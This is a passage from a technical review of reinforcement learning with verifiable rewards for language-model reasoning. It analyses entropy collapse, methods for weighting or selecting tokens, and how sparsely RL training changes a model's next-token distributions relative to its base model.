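where A₁ and A₂ are the average advantages of rollouts that continue with each token. If the likelier token leads to a right answer even slightly more often, probability flows toward it and entropy falls. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was high early in training, which they interpret as a sign that the model's confidence was well calibrated, and that it later declined but stayed mostly positive. A competent model thus tends to lose entropy because its first choices are usually better than its others.

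Tests of this account have given mixed results. Cui and colleagues report that covariance and entropy change matched, but *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only small rank correlations between them. Yu and colleagues found that the formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 95.5 percent of the intervals between checkpoints, excluding failed runs. Their result is compatible with the weak correlations because the two papers tested different steps of the argument. Yu and colleagues put measured logit changes into the formula, which tests only the link from logits to entropy. *Revisiting Entropy* used advantages in place of logit changes, which the theory allows under plain gradient descent. Actual training uses more elaborate optimisers, such as DAPO's AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight according to that weight's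 past gradients. *Revisiting Entropy* suggests this mismatch as the reason for its weak correlations. The link from logits to entropy therefore looks sound, but the link from advantages to logits is only approximate.

A small share of token updates makes large positive contributions to the covariance and accounts for much of the entropy loss, which suggests treating those tokens separately. Cui and colleagues tried two methods. Clip-Cov drops the gradient of a small random selection of tokens with positive covariance, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the largest values. For Qwen2.5-32B, the *Recipe* page in the documentation of verl, an open-source training library, lists an average of 45.8 percent for GRPO, 47.2 with clip-higher, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. On AIME 2024, clip-higher (35.6) beat Clip-Cov (32.3) and nearly matched KL-Cov (36.8).

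*What Broke & Why* reached a similar diagnosis after several failed runs, attributing the collapse to particular tokens on which the model had become overconfident. A bonus for average entropy is spread over all tokens, so it cannot single these out. No setting of the bonus was stable. A small one failed to stop the collapse, and a large one turned the output into noise. Clip-higher only delayed the collapse. Targeting particular tokens can also fail. In the runs by Yu and colleagues, the 7B model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 percent on MATH500 to 0.2 percent within 400 steps, as its responses filled the length limit without giving an answer.

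### Entropy as a ceiling on credit

The calculations so far concern the size of an update and leave open whether the update is deserved. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* connects the two with a thought experiment. Take all the ways a response could continue from a given position, and keep only those that end in a right answer. If the next-token distribution among these is the same as the model's ordinary one, the choice of token has no bearing on success. If it differs, the difference is what an ideal training signal would teach. Averaged over right and wrong outcomes, the KL divergence between the two distributions equals the mutual information between the token and the reward, which cannot exceed the entropy:

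I(token; reward) ≤ H

Entropy sets an upper limit on a token's credit for the outcome but doesn't estimate that credit. At the 99–1 position, the token can carry at most 0.056 nats of information about the outcome. At an even choice between two tokens, it can carry up to 0.693 nats, but it may carry none.

A reward with two values has an entropy of at most log 2, so no token can carry more than 0.693 nats of information about it, however high the token's own entropy. In the census by Wang and colleagues, the cutoff for the top fifth of tokens was 0.672 nats, so higher entropy within that fifth hardly raises the possible credit. The bound is also an average for one position, and a mistake at any one of the many confident positions can still ruin an answer.

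In the paper's "signed capacity" view, entropy limits how much there is to learn at a position, and the sign of the advantage determines the direction of learning. To test this, the researchers divided the tokens by whether the answer was right and whether the token's entropy was above the group's average, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each of the four sets separately. Training on the confident tokens of right answers made entropy collapse, as the covariance account predicts. This training needed 5.5 times as many steps as training on the uncertain tokens of right answers to reach the same average score on AIME 2024, and trailed by 12 percent on the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. Training on wrong answers preserved more entropy, and progress was again faster with the uncertain tokens, by a factor of about 1.5.

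Uncertain tokens have larger gradients, so they would move the model faster even if they carried no more information about the answer. Gradient size could therefore explain the difference in speed, but it less easily explains the lasting gap in problems solved.

### Shared weights and irrelevant choices

All of these derivations treat the logits at each position as numbers that training can move independently. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) states this as an explicit assumption, while noting that a real model computes its logits from entangled internal parameters. An update at position t therefore also changes the logits at another position s, by roughly

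Δz(s) ≈ η·A·K(s, t)·g(t)

where the matrix K(s, t) measures how far the weights that affect the logits at t also affect those at s. An entropy mask removes a confident token's own gradient, but K carries the gradients of the remaining tokens to that position, so its probabilities change anyway. The sharing works in the other direction as well. Thousands of small gradients from confident positions can add up to a considerable change in the weights if they point the same way, and the length of each one taken separately gives no indication of whether they do.

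Softmax partly protects confident positions from this spillover. A small shift in the gap between two tokens' logits changes their probabilities by 0.25 per unit of shift when the tokens are equally likely, but by only 0.01 when the split is 99–1. A large shift can still overcome this protection, since narrowing the gap by 4.6 would make a 99–1 split even.

Tokens can receive the same advantage even if they differ in how much they affect the answer. If a right answer contains "thus" where the model was equally likely to write "therefore", the token gets the full positive advantage and a large gradient. Over many rollouts the effect averages out, because both words lead to right answers equally often and A₁ − A₂ is zero. In any single batch, however, the gradient is as large as it would be at a choice between a sound method and a hopeless one. A large gradient shows that training can easily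 change the model's choice at that position, but not that the choice affected the answer. Finding out whether it did requires replacing the token and letting the model finish the response from there.

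## Whether entropy finds the tokens that decide the answer

The term "forking token" assumes that repeated runs will draw different tokens where the model is uncertain, that different tokens will send the reasoning in different directions, and that those directions will end in different answers. High entropy guarantees only the first of these. Zhao and colleagues give a minimal example in which the other two fail. A response consists of two tokens, each as random as a coin toss, so both positions have an entropy of 0.693 nats, but the reward depends only on the second token.

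### Finding forks by resampling

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such decisive tokens in responses by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They started from a single response to a question. At every position, they listed up to ten tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 5 percent. They added each listed token to the text before that position and had the model finish the response 30 times. A second model, Google's Gemini Flash, extracted the final answer from each continuation. This gave a distribution of final answers for every listed token. They then averaged the distributions at each position, weighting each by its token's probability, to get a single distribution for that position.

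One statistical test then detects sudden changes along the response. It measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from its starting point, fits the resulting curve with straight segments, and checks whether the curve has at least one break. For a question about an American actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common until the model wrote "Mia", the start of the name Mia Sara, at position 34. After that, nearly every continuation ended with the wrong actress. The test found breaks in 63 percent of the puzzles about joining the last letters of names, about 30 percent of the mathematical word problems, and none of the coin-flip puzzles.

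A second test considers the tokens that the model could have drawn but did not. At each position, it adds up the probability of all alternatives that would have greatly shifted the answers (by about 42 percentage points if there are only two possible answers). It then computes the chance of reaching the end of the response without drawing any of them, which averaged between 13 and 33 percent, depending on the task. The chance can be this low even if no single position carries a high risk, since a 2 percent risk at each of 100 positions leaves a chance of only 13 percent.

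Some forks were in unexpected places. In one word problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

An entropy ranking would catch some of these forks and miss others. In a physics question, the decisive token was the first digit of the answer, where "9" had a probability of 54 percent and "8" had 29 percent. The entropy there is at least 0.99 nats, above the 0.672 cutoff for the top fifth of tokens in the Qwen3-8B census. But an alternative with a probability of only 5 percent also qualifies for resampling, and if the top token has the other 95 percent, the entropy is 0.20 nats. Bigelow and colleagues tested whether forks exist, and their results don't show how many of them have high entropy.

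The procedure also needs about a million generated tokens to analyse one response, which limited the study to 30 questions per task. Measuring entropy requires no extra tokens, because it can be calculated from probabilities that the training software already computes.

### What a fork is worth

Zhao and colleagues turn the idea of a fork into a number. Let Q(v) be the chance of a right answer if the model continues with token v, and let Q̄ be the average of Q over the model's next-token choices. The forking value of the position is the variance

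ν = Σ p(v) [Q(v) − Q̄]²

which splits into two factors:

ν = C · κ

The fork probability C = 1 − Σ p(v)² is the chance that two independent draws differ. It also determined the expected squared gradient in the previous section. The fork consequence κ is half the average squared difference in Q between two draws that differ.

Suppose a model is equally likely to choose either of two methods, one of which succeeds 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. Then C is 0.5, κ is 0.18 and the forking value is 0.09. If the model is equally likely to write "thus" or "therefore", C is also 0.5, but κ and the forking value are zero.

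The forking values in a response have an expected sum of V(1 − V), where V is the model's chance of success before it starts writing. That chance moves to either 0 or 1 as the model writes, and its changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to this total. For a question that the model solves half the time, the expected sum is 0.25, and the choice between the two methods above would account for more than a third of it.

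The forking value is at most C/2, and C is at most the entropy, so entropy limits the forking value much as it limits a token's information about the reward. If two tokens have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the forking value is at most 0.0099, even if the rare token always makes the answer wrong. At an uncertain position, the forking value can be high or low depending on κ, which can't be determined from the next-token distribution.

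### Long tails and the top-2 margin

Entropy can also overstate how close a choice between tokens is. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and thirty others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 1.63 nats. That is more than twice the 0.69 nats of an even choice between two tokens, even though the first token is far more likely than any other. The fork probability, which is the chance that two independent samples differ, is almost the same in both cases, at 0.507 and 0.5.

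Zhao and colleagues' measurements of Qwen3-8B-Base suggest that such long tails are common among its most uncertain tokens. In wrong responses, the top 2.5 percent of tokens by entropy averaged 3.65 nats, equivalent to an even choice among about 38 tokens. On average, the token the model drew and its three most likely alternatives held only 48 percent of the probability, leaving more than half for the tail.

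Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, propose a measure that ignores the tail. Their top-2 margin is the gap between the two largest probabilities:

M = p₁ − p₂

The margin is 0.69 in the example with thirty rivals and zero at the even choice. It is converted to a score that is 0 for margins of 0.9 or more, 1 for margins of 0.3 or less, and linear in between. The example with thirty rivals therefore scores 0.35, and the even choice scores 1. Because the thresholds are fixed, a position's score doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

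In training, the score redistributes a response's advantage among its tokens and leaves the average unchanged. For example, if a rewarded response has three tokens with margins of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20, their scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. The method converts these scores to weights of 1, 2 and 4, so the tokens receive 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71 times the response's advantage. In a penalised response the order reverses, and the token predicted with the most confidence receives the largest share of the penalty.

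In five training runs of MiniCPM5-2B-Base, each with a different sample of problems, this raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 29.40 percent with ordinary GRPO to 35.95 percent, with a gain in every run. Three runs of Qwen3-4B-Base gained an average of 4.75 points, which Liu and colleagues regard as only suggestive. The trained models also wrote answers two to three times as long, and the two largest gains came where the GRPO model's answers were unusually short, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of better credit assignment from that of longer reasoning.

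Liu and colleagues do not claim that the margin finds forks better than entropy does, and they compare it only with GRPO. The margin can also misjudge which tokens matter. It gives the highest score to an even choice between "thus" and "therefore", which mean the same thing. In the thirty-rival example, the model still picks one of the rivals in 30 percent of draws, so if most of the rivals lead to a wrong answer, the position is an important fork despite its wide margin.

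### Synonyms that look like forks

In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) mainly complain that entropy can be high where the model is choosing between interchangeable words. They trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether two numbers in a company's financial documents refer to the same fact. In one response, a position had high entropy because either "company" or "company's" was likely to come next, though the choice didn't affect the answer.

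Their remedy, rollout-based forking token detection, is a version of resampling that takes less compute. It picks the five positions with the highest entropy in a response and tries the three most likely alternative tokens at each one. The model completes the response ten times after each substitution. A position counts as a fork if more than half of the completions for any one alternative reach a different verdict from the original response.

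The words that passed this test depended on how the model had been trained. After supervised fine-tuning on written explanations followed by RLVR, they were often words about the task, such as "different", "annual" and "operating income". After RLVR alone, they were more often connecting words such as "but", "if" and "because". So at least in this task, some of the connecting words on the original list of high-entropy tokens change the verdict, not just the phrasing.

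The case of "company" shows that the synonym problem exists, but a single case is little evidence of how often it occurs. The procedure examines only the five most uncertain positions, so it can reject false forks there but cannot find forks at positions with low entropy. The task also has only two possible answers, whereas in a competition problem a changed answer is usually another wrong one.

### Planning tokens

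Another way to test entropy is to define the important tokens by their role in the argument. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish planning tokens, which belong to phrases such as "let's try a different approach", from tokens that carry out a plan. To find planning phrases automatically, they collect all sequences of three to five words from a large set of successful solutions and group those with similar meanings. They keep the 20% of groups that appear in the most solutions and count every token in those groups' phrases as a planning token.

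Most planning tokens were in the top 30 percent by entropy, but fewer than 10 percent of the tokens in that group were planning tokens. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that high entropy is a poor indicator of strategic function, because much of it reflects variation in wording or calculation.

Part of this asymmetry arises because planning tokens are rare and the selection is broad. If 3 percent of all tokens are planning tokens, they can make up at most a tenth of the top 30 percent by entropy, even if all of them are in it. Still, the result shows that training only on high-entropy tokens mostly means training on tokens outside planning phrases.

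It doesn't show that those other tokens are unimportant. The definition of planning tokens depends on how common a phrase is and involves no resampling. "Let's see" can count as planning even when nothing follows from it, and a wrong digit that ruins the answer counts as execution. The evidence that planning matters is less direct. GPT-4o sorted the errors in failed responses, and in every model examined, training had reduced planning errors more than other errors.

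The group also used its definition in training, raising each planning token's advantage by a fifth of its absolute value, which strengthens rewards and softens penalties. Compared with GRPO, this raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 24.9 to 31.0 percent on AIME 2024 and from 83.0 to 89.0 percent on MATH500. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scores rose on four of six tests and fell on two, all by about two points or less. Qwen2.5-7B-Base reached 80.2 percent on MATH500 with the planning rule and 57.4 percent with a bonus that rewards entropy at every token. This is evidence against rewarding entropy everywhere, but it doesn't test the 20 percent mask, which is a different intervention.

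### Rare tokens such as "wait"

Entropy measures the model's uncertainty at a position, so selecting high-entropy positions may miss an improbable token that redirects an argument where the model is confident. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, studied low-probability draws of words like "wait", "however" or "perhaps", which they call reasoning sparks. Standard GRPO gradually eliminated them. Adding an entropy bonus didn't bring them back. It made irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" more frequent, and performance then collapsed even sooner than without the bonus.

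Huang and colleagues distinguish sparks, the useful improbable tokens, from noise by relying on the observation that sparks tend to be more probable. Their method, Lp-Reg, discards every token whose probability is below 2 percent of the most probable token's and rescales the rest to sum to one. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.97, the threshold is 0.0194, so the method keeps "wait" at 0.025 and discards "cost" at 0.005. If the model has drawn "wait" in a response with a negative advantage, and the draw is among the least probable 1 percent or so in the batch, the method adds a KL penalty that keeps training from pushing the word's probability toward zero.

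The entropy at this position is only 0.15 nats, so the 20 percent mask would normally exclude it. "Wait" would then avoid the penalty, but it would also get no reward when it led to a right answer.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* lists "wait" among the tokens with the highest average entropy, which seems to conflict with this account. Both can be true, because the paper averaged entropy over every occurrence of the word, and a high average can include many low-entropy occurrences.

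On Qwen3-14B-Base, Lp-Reg averaged 60.17 percent over five mathematics tests, 2.66 points above earlier methods. The baselines included the mask. The result supports protecting some improbable tokens, but it is only indirect evidence that those tokens decide answers. The researchers identified sparks by their wording and probability, but showing that "wait" is a fork would require continuing the response with and without it.

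*TIP* suggests that some low-entropy tokens matter in distillation, but this applies only partly to RLVR. In distillation, a teacher model provides feedback on every token, so discarding a token can lose useful feedback even if that token never affects the final answer.

### How forking value falls with entropy

The most direct evidence in favour of entropy comes from Zhao and colleagues, who measured forking values at positions with different entropies. They sampled responses by Qwen3-8B-Base to 288 training problems, selected 294 correct and 672 incorrect ones, and ranked the tokens within each response by entropy. In each response, they examined 24 positions spread over all the tokens except the fifth with the lowest entropy. At each position, they tried the token the model had sampled and the three most likely alternatives, and generated eight continuations from each.

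These are some of the averages for right responses, with the fork probability and forking value calculated as if those four tokens were the only options:

| Entropy rank within the response | Entropy (nats) | Fork probability | Forking value (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2.5% | 2.49 | 0.637 | 3.93 |
| 10–15% | 1.05 | 0.398 | 0.88 |
| 20–30% | 0.50 | 0.206 | 0.70 |
| 40–60% | 0.11 | 0.039 | 0.14 |
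| 60–80% | 0.02 | 0.008 | −0.03 |

(The last value is negative because of sampling noise. A true variance cannot be.)

The fork probability falls roughly exponentially, halving with every 11 percent of the ranking in right responses and every 16 percent in wrong ones. This alone is weak evidence that entropy marks the tokens that decide the answer, because entropy and fork probability come from the same next-token distribution and would almost certainly fall together. The forking value is the real test because it depends on how the continuations end.

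Entropy passes that test on average. The top fifth of tokens by entropy held 68 percent of the total forking value in right responses and 63 percent in wrong ones, compared with the 20 percent expected from a random fifth. A second measurement, with 3.58 million continuations and a broader choice of alternatives, gave 62 and 82 percent respectively. The top fifth therefore holds three to four times as much forking value as expected by chance, but roughly a fifth to two fifths of the value lies outside it.

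Entropy predicts how often the model's draws will diverge, but it predicts little about how much the divergence matters, except at a few extremely uncertain tokens. In the second measurement, κ was roughly flat from the top 2.5 to the top 20 percent of the ranking. It was about twice as high between 0.5 and 2.5 percent, and about six times as high in the top 0.25 percent, which is roughly two tokens per response. Below the top 20 percent, the estimates were too noisy to reveal a trend.

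Strong forks must be rare even among the most uncertain tokens. The top 2.5 percent had an average forking value of 0.0039 in right responses. If a strong fork has a value of 0.09, like the choice between the two methods above, at most one in 23 of these tokens could be strong forks. In wrong responses, the average was 0.0011, so the limit is one in 84. The first set of estimates also adds up to two or three times the theoretical maximum, so its absolute values are probably too high and strong forks may be even rarer.

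The share of fork probability that a fixed cutoff captures also varies by model and changes during training. If the fitted exponential held exactly, the top fifth of tokens by entropy would contain about 71 percent of the fork probability in right responses by Qwen3-8B-Base, but 44 percent in responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By the end of a 400-step run, the same calculation gives 92 percent for right responses and 38 percent for wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues suspect that when average entropy is high, many uncertain tokens are choices between interchangeable wordings, and ranking by entropy no longer finds forks.

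### Other ways of selecting tokens

Zhao and colleagues built their training method, CreditFilter, on this curve. It gives a weight of 1 to the token at the top of the entropy ranking. In correct responses the weight halves with every 10 percent down the ranking, to a minimum of 0.1, and in incorrect responses it halves with every 14 percent. Over three runs of Qwen3-8B-Base, CreditFilter averaged 86.0 percent on MATH500, 32.6 percent on AIME 2024 and 25.8 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 78.3, 22.1 and 16.7 percent for DAPO.

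To test whether the entropy order matters, a control experiment kept the same set of weights but assigned them to tokens at random. It scored 2.7 points below CreditFilter on MATH500, 8.3 below on AIME 2024 and 6.0 below on AIME 2025. However, each version had only one run, with the problems in the same order, and the AIME gaps are not much larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

Token selection also accounts for only part of the gain over DAPO. CreditFilter reduces the reward on problems that the model already solves most of the time. Without this reduction, it scored 3.8 points below DAPO on MATH500 but 6 points above it on AIME 2024. The full method also trained on about twice as many tokens as DAPO because its responses were longer.

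Other researchers have replaced entropy with other quantities. Few compare their choice with the entropy mask under the same conditions, so the results below cannot be used to rank these quantities.

| Selector | What it measures | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy rank, Zhao and colleagues | Uncertainty relative to the rest of the response | 4 to 5 points above the mask on three tests, one run each |
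| Surprisal (STARE), tested by Zhao and colleagues | How improbable the drawn token was | Level with the mask on MATH500, 11 and 8 points below it on AIME, one run each |
| Relative Surprisal Index, Lv and colleagues | Surprise of the drawn token relative to the position's entropy | 2 to 3 points above GRPO, while the mask stayed within 1 point of it |
| Distributional deviation, *Beyond Entropy* | Distance of a token's distribution from the group average | 8.8 points above GRPO on grade-school problems |
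| Top-2 margin, Liu and colleagues | Closeness of the two leading candidates | 6.6 and 4.8 points above GRPO for two models |
| Planning phrases, Wang, Xu and colleagues | Membership in a common strategic phrase | Up to 6 points above GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base |

The two surprisal methods use surprisal differently. STARE uses it to keep entropy stable, and did worse than plain DAPO on AIME in this comparison. The index of Lv and colleagues excludes tokens whose surprisal is far from what the position's entropy would predict. It would exclude a "wait" drawn with probability 0.025 from a nearly certain distribution, which Lp-Reg tries to protect. Both approaches have reported gains, so they cannot both be improving training simply by finding the same decisive tokens.

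Distributional deviation selects unusual positions, where the model may or may not be uncertain. Its large gain is hard to attribute to the selection, because training on the rejected tokens also beat GRPO.

None of the selectors in the table resamples continuations during training. CreditFilter comes closest, because measured forks informed its weights. Zhao and colleagues checked how well those weights match the measured forking values. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the weights score 0.61 for right responses and 0.64 for wrong ones, while keeping the top 20 percent of tokens within each response scores 0.40 and 0.51. The two rules gave similar accuracy over three runs, although models trained with CreditFilter finished more of their answers within the length limit.

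## How many output positions change

Entropy and forking value each describe a single model, so seeing what training changed requires comparing the base model with the RL model. *Sparse but Critical* compares their next-token distributions rather than their weights, because weights are hard to interpret and the distributions fully determine what a model writes.

### Running two models over one text

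A researcher feeds the question and a finished response to both models and computes the JS divergence, or another measure of difference, at each position. The response is fixed, so a disagreement at one position does not change the text that follows. The researcher then counts the positions where the measure exceeds a threshold.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made this kind of comparison in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* to find out what turns an untuned language model into a chat assistant. They had the chat version of Llama-2 answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable token, and checked where the untuned Llama-2 ranked each of those tokens. The untuned model ranked 77.7 percent of them first and 92.2 percent among its top three. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as greetings, "However" and safety disclaimers, and the two models differed most near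 the start of an answer.

*Nudging* (2024) found that base and chat models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. The base model's most likely token had a probability below 0.5 at only 11 percent of positions, but these included over 80 percent of the positions that chat tuning had changed.

### What the count depends on

*Sparse but Critical* uses responses written by the RL model, while a second study, described below, uses responses written by the base model. Suppose training has taught a model to check its answers. The RL model's responses contain these checks, and the first word of each one probably counts as a change. In the base model's responses, the comparison can show that the RL model would have started a check, but not what it would have written next. Even with the RL model's text, the count can be low, because the base model may continue a check just as the RL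 model does once it is under way. A new habit several sentences long may therefore add only one or two changed positions. Lin and colleagues saw something similar in chat models, where the untuned model fluently completed an answer that began "Thank you for asking! The".

The count also depends on how a change is defined. If the probabilities of two tokens go from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the most likely token changes, although the JS divergence is only 0.0002. If they go from 99% and 1% to 60% and 40%, the most likely token stays the same, but the divergence is 0.14. Counting only changes in the most likely token therefore favours positions where the base model was already close to a tie, which is part of the reason the changed positions have high entropy.

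A third option is to rank the token that the trained model generated. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) defines a token's base rank as one plus the number of tokens that the base model scores higher, and calls the token shifted if its rank is above three. When responses are sampled, some tokens rank below first place even if a model is compared with itself. For example, if the model gives two tokens probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, 40 percent of its samples have rank 2. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by always taking the most probable token.

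Truncating the distributions before comparing them can hide or exaggerate a change. Generation software often uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p, discards the others and rescales what is left. *Sparse but Critical* samples with a p of 0.7 and computes its divergences on the truncated distributions. If the base model splits the probability between two tokens 99–1 and the RL model splits it 75–25, truncation leaves only the first token in both cases, and the divergence falls from 0.08 to zero. If the splits are 72–28 for the base model and 68–32 for the RL model, truncation removes the second token from the base model only, and the divergence rises from 0.001 to 0.13.

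### The census on Qwen2.5-32B

*Sparse but Critical* compares Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it, one using DAPO and the other, SimpleRL, using GRPO under tighter constraints. Each RL model wrote 32 responses to every AIME 2024 problem. The divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 83 percent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 percent for SimpleRL. In a 5,000-token response, those rates would leave fewer than 850 positions with a larger divergence for DAPO and fewer than 100 for SimpleRL.

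The study gives no numerical threshold for "near zero". Truncation must also create part of the spike at zero in its histograms, because the truncated distributions are identical whenever both models give the same token a probability of at least 0.7. To check the effect of truncation, the team recomputed the divergences from estimates of the full distributions and also sampled responses with a p of 0.8 and 0.9. The changes remained sparse. They were also sparse on AIME 2025, on a test of graduate-level science questions, in a Qwen3-8B model trained for longer, and in Mistral-Small-24B, which comes from a different model family.

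The gap between DAPO and SimpleRL is hard to attribute to any one cause. DAPO allows larger upward changes in probability and omits the KL penalty, but the two models also trained on different data. DAPO raised the AIME 2024 score from about 8 to 45 percent, while SimpleRL raised it only to about 26 percent, so SimpleRL's greater sparsity may partly reflect its smaller improvement.

Average divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. The team measured position as a fraction of the response's length because lengths vary greatly. They connect the early peak with the choice of an approach and the late rise with the format of the answer and the decision to stop. But strong divergences occurred throughout individual responses.

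### Changed first choices on MATH500

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, instead counted the positions where the most probable token changed. The base model answered the MATH500 problems, always taking its most probable token, and at each position they recorded the RL model's most probable token. They then split the changed positions according to whether the RL model's token was among the base model's top five.

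| Base model and training method | Changed, new choice in base top five | Changed, new choice outside top five | Mean base rank of new choice | Base entropy relative to unchanged positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.30 | 7.58 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 | 8.27 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 | 9.41 times |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 | 12.63 times |

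In total, the first choice changed at 1.0 to 4.1 percent of positions. The new first choices had a mean rank of 2.14 to 2.39 in the base model, where the minimum possible was 2, so training mostly promoted the base model's second choice.

The table shows that roughly 1 percent of the changed positions in the three GRPO pairs, and 3 percent in the PPO pair, have a new first choice from outside the base model's top five. For the PPO pair, that is about one token in every 800. These figures contradict the paper's abstract, which claims that the promoted token always lies within the top five, and its text, which reports no exceptions in any pair of models. The exceptions are rare, but the count doesn't measure how much they matter.

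These percentages are not directly comparable with the 17 percent or less that remains for DAPO in the Qwen2.5-32B census, because Akgül and colleagues used easier problems, text from the base model and a different definition of change, and they did not include a DAPO-trained model.

### Confident positions and common words

In the Qwen2.5-32B census, the positions that SimpleRL changed strongly, those with a JS divergence above 0.1, were mostly ones where the base model was uncertain, as the high entropy ratios in the table would suggest. DAPO's strongly changed positions covered a wide range of entropies and included many where the base model had been confident. Under both methods, the positions that hardly changed were mostly confident ones, though some had high entropy.

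Both results can be true. Akgül and colleagues report averages, which can be high even if some changed positions have low entropy. Their count of first choices also leaves out positions where a confident prediction became less likely but remained the first choice. The DAPO result still matters to researchers who want to find changes from the base model alone, because an entropy threshold would miss some of the strongest changes and select uncertain positions that training left unchanged.

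The token at a position is also a poor guide to how much that position changes. Under DAPO, the tokens at strongly changed positions included ordinary function words, words that mark steps of reasoning and pieces of equations. The tokens at positions that barely changed were mostly digits, operators and other parts of formulas. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at strongly changed positions because it is so common, but the divergence was low at the great majority of its occurrences.

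### Whether the new choices are new

At about 30 percent of the strongly changed positions, the RL model and the base model had the same most probable token, and training had changed only its probability. Over 80 percent of DAPO's most probable tokens at these positions, and over 90 percent of SimpleRL's, were among the base model's top three. In lists of the two or more most probable tokens, SimpleRL shared over 80 percent with the base model on average, and DAPO shared slightly less.

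Only about 5 percent of DAPO's top-ranked tokens at these positions had a probability below 1 percent in the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. *Sparse but Critical* concludes that RLVR mainly redistributes probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model. It adds that the rare exceptions may matter, since DAPO, the stronger model, had more of them.

This pattern does not hold for all reinforcement learning, because how far a model moves beyond the base model's candidates depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) studied RLRT, a method that reverses a teacher's signal to encourage exploration. It compared models on 30 hard problems that the base model solved at most twice in eight attempts, using the same JS threshold of 0.1. At the strongly changed positions, the RLRT model and its base shared only about half of their top 20 tokens.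 RLRT also ranked tokens with a base probability below 0.1 percent first more than ten times as often as the other methods tested.

### How clipping affects the changes

Since clipping limits how fast improbable tokens can gain probability, it should affect both how many positions change and which tokens are promoted there. The Qwen Pilot Team tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO twice on the same data, with the upper clipping limit at 0.28 in one run and 0.2 in the other. This isolates the effect of clipping better than the comparison between DAPO and SimpleRL, but with only one run per setting, we don't know how much results vary between runs.

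With the stricter clipping limit, fewer positions changed, but the largest changes were larger, and average divergence at the start of the response was higher. The strongly changed positions were mainly those where the base model's predictions had been uncertain. The looser limit produced more strong changes where the predictions had been confident, and it more often gave the highest probability to a token to which the base model had assigned very low probability. DAPO's changes to confident predictions therefore seem to come at least partly from its higher clipping limit.

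In short lists of the most probable tokens, the model trained with the looser limit shares fewer tokens with the base model, as one would expect, but in longer lists the model trained with the stricter limit shares fewer. The stricter run ended with much lower entropy, so one or two tokens held most of the probability and the rest held very little. Reordering those low-probability tokens can change the list without noticeably changing what the model writes.

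### How the changes develop during training

The same team compared saved checkpoints from a DAPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the base model, using responses from the final model throughout. The divergence grew steadily, and fastest at the positions that had already changed most. The largest 1 and 5 percent of changes grew faster than the rest, while most positions barely changed.

They also compared the strongly changed positions at each checkpoint with those of the final model, dividing the number of positions in both sets by the number in at least one. This overlap rose slowly for most of the run, then sharply near the end. Part of the rise is inevitable, since the final model overlaps perfectly with itself. The late rise still suggests that an early checkpoint is a poor guide to where the final model will differ. The high-entropy positions that Wang and colleagues tracked through training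 were more stable.

### Denser changes under supervised fine-tuning

To test whether any fine-tuning changes only a few positions, the Qwen Pilot Team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B for five passes over 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model differed strongly from the base model at many more positions than the DAPO model did. Divergence was again highest at the start of the response, but it stayed elevated throughout. More of the new top-ranked tokens came from outside the base model's top three, and more of them had low probability under the base model.

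*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also found lower KL divergence and fewer changes in token rank after RL than after SFT, in models trained on mathematics. The RL model mainly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", while the SFT model also shifted many words unrelated to the task. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models on reasoning problems built from computer programs. After GRPO, 95.1 percent of tokens were the ones the base model ranked first, and 0.2 percent ranked below its top three. After SFT, the figures were 78.9 and 5.5 percent, close to those for Llama-2's chat version, whose training also included SFT.

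Fine-tuning therefore does not always produce sparse output changes, but these experiments do not show which feature of RL makes the changes sparse. In the Qwen2.5-32B comparison, both the training objective and the source of the training text differed. An SFT model that imitates another model's style will diverge from its base wherever the styles differ, regardless of how well it reasons. None of these comparisons includes a model fine-tuned on its own correct answers, which would separate the effect of the text's source from that of the objective.

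Measuring each model on its own responses also complicates the comparison. The SFT model's strongly changed positions were more concentrated than DAPO's where the base model had high entropy. *Sparse but Critical* notes that this may be partly because the SFT model's text is unlike the base model's own, which raises the base model's entropy throughout.

### Why "near zero" is not "nothing"

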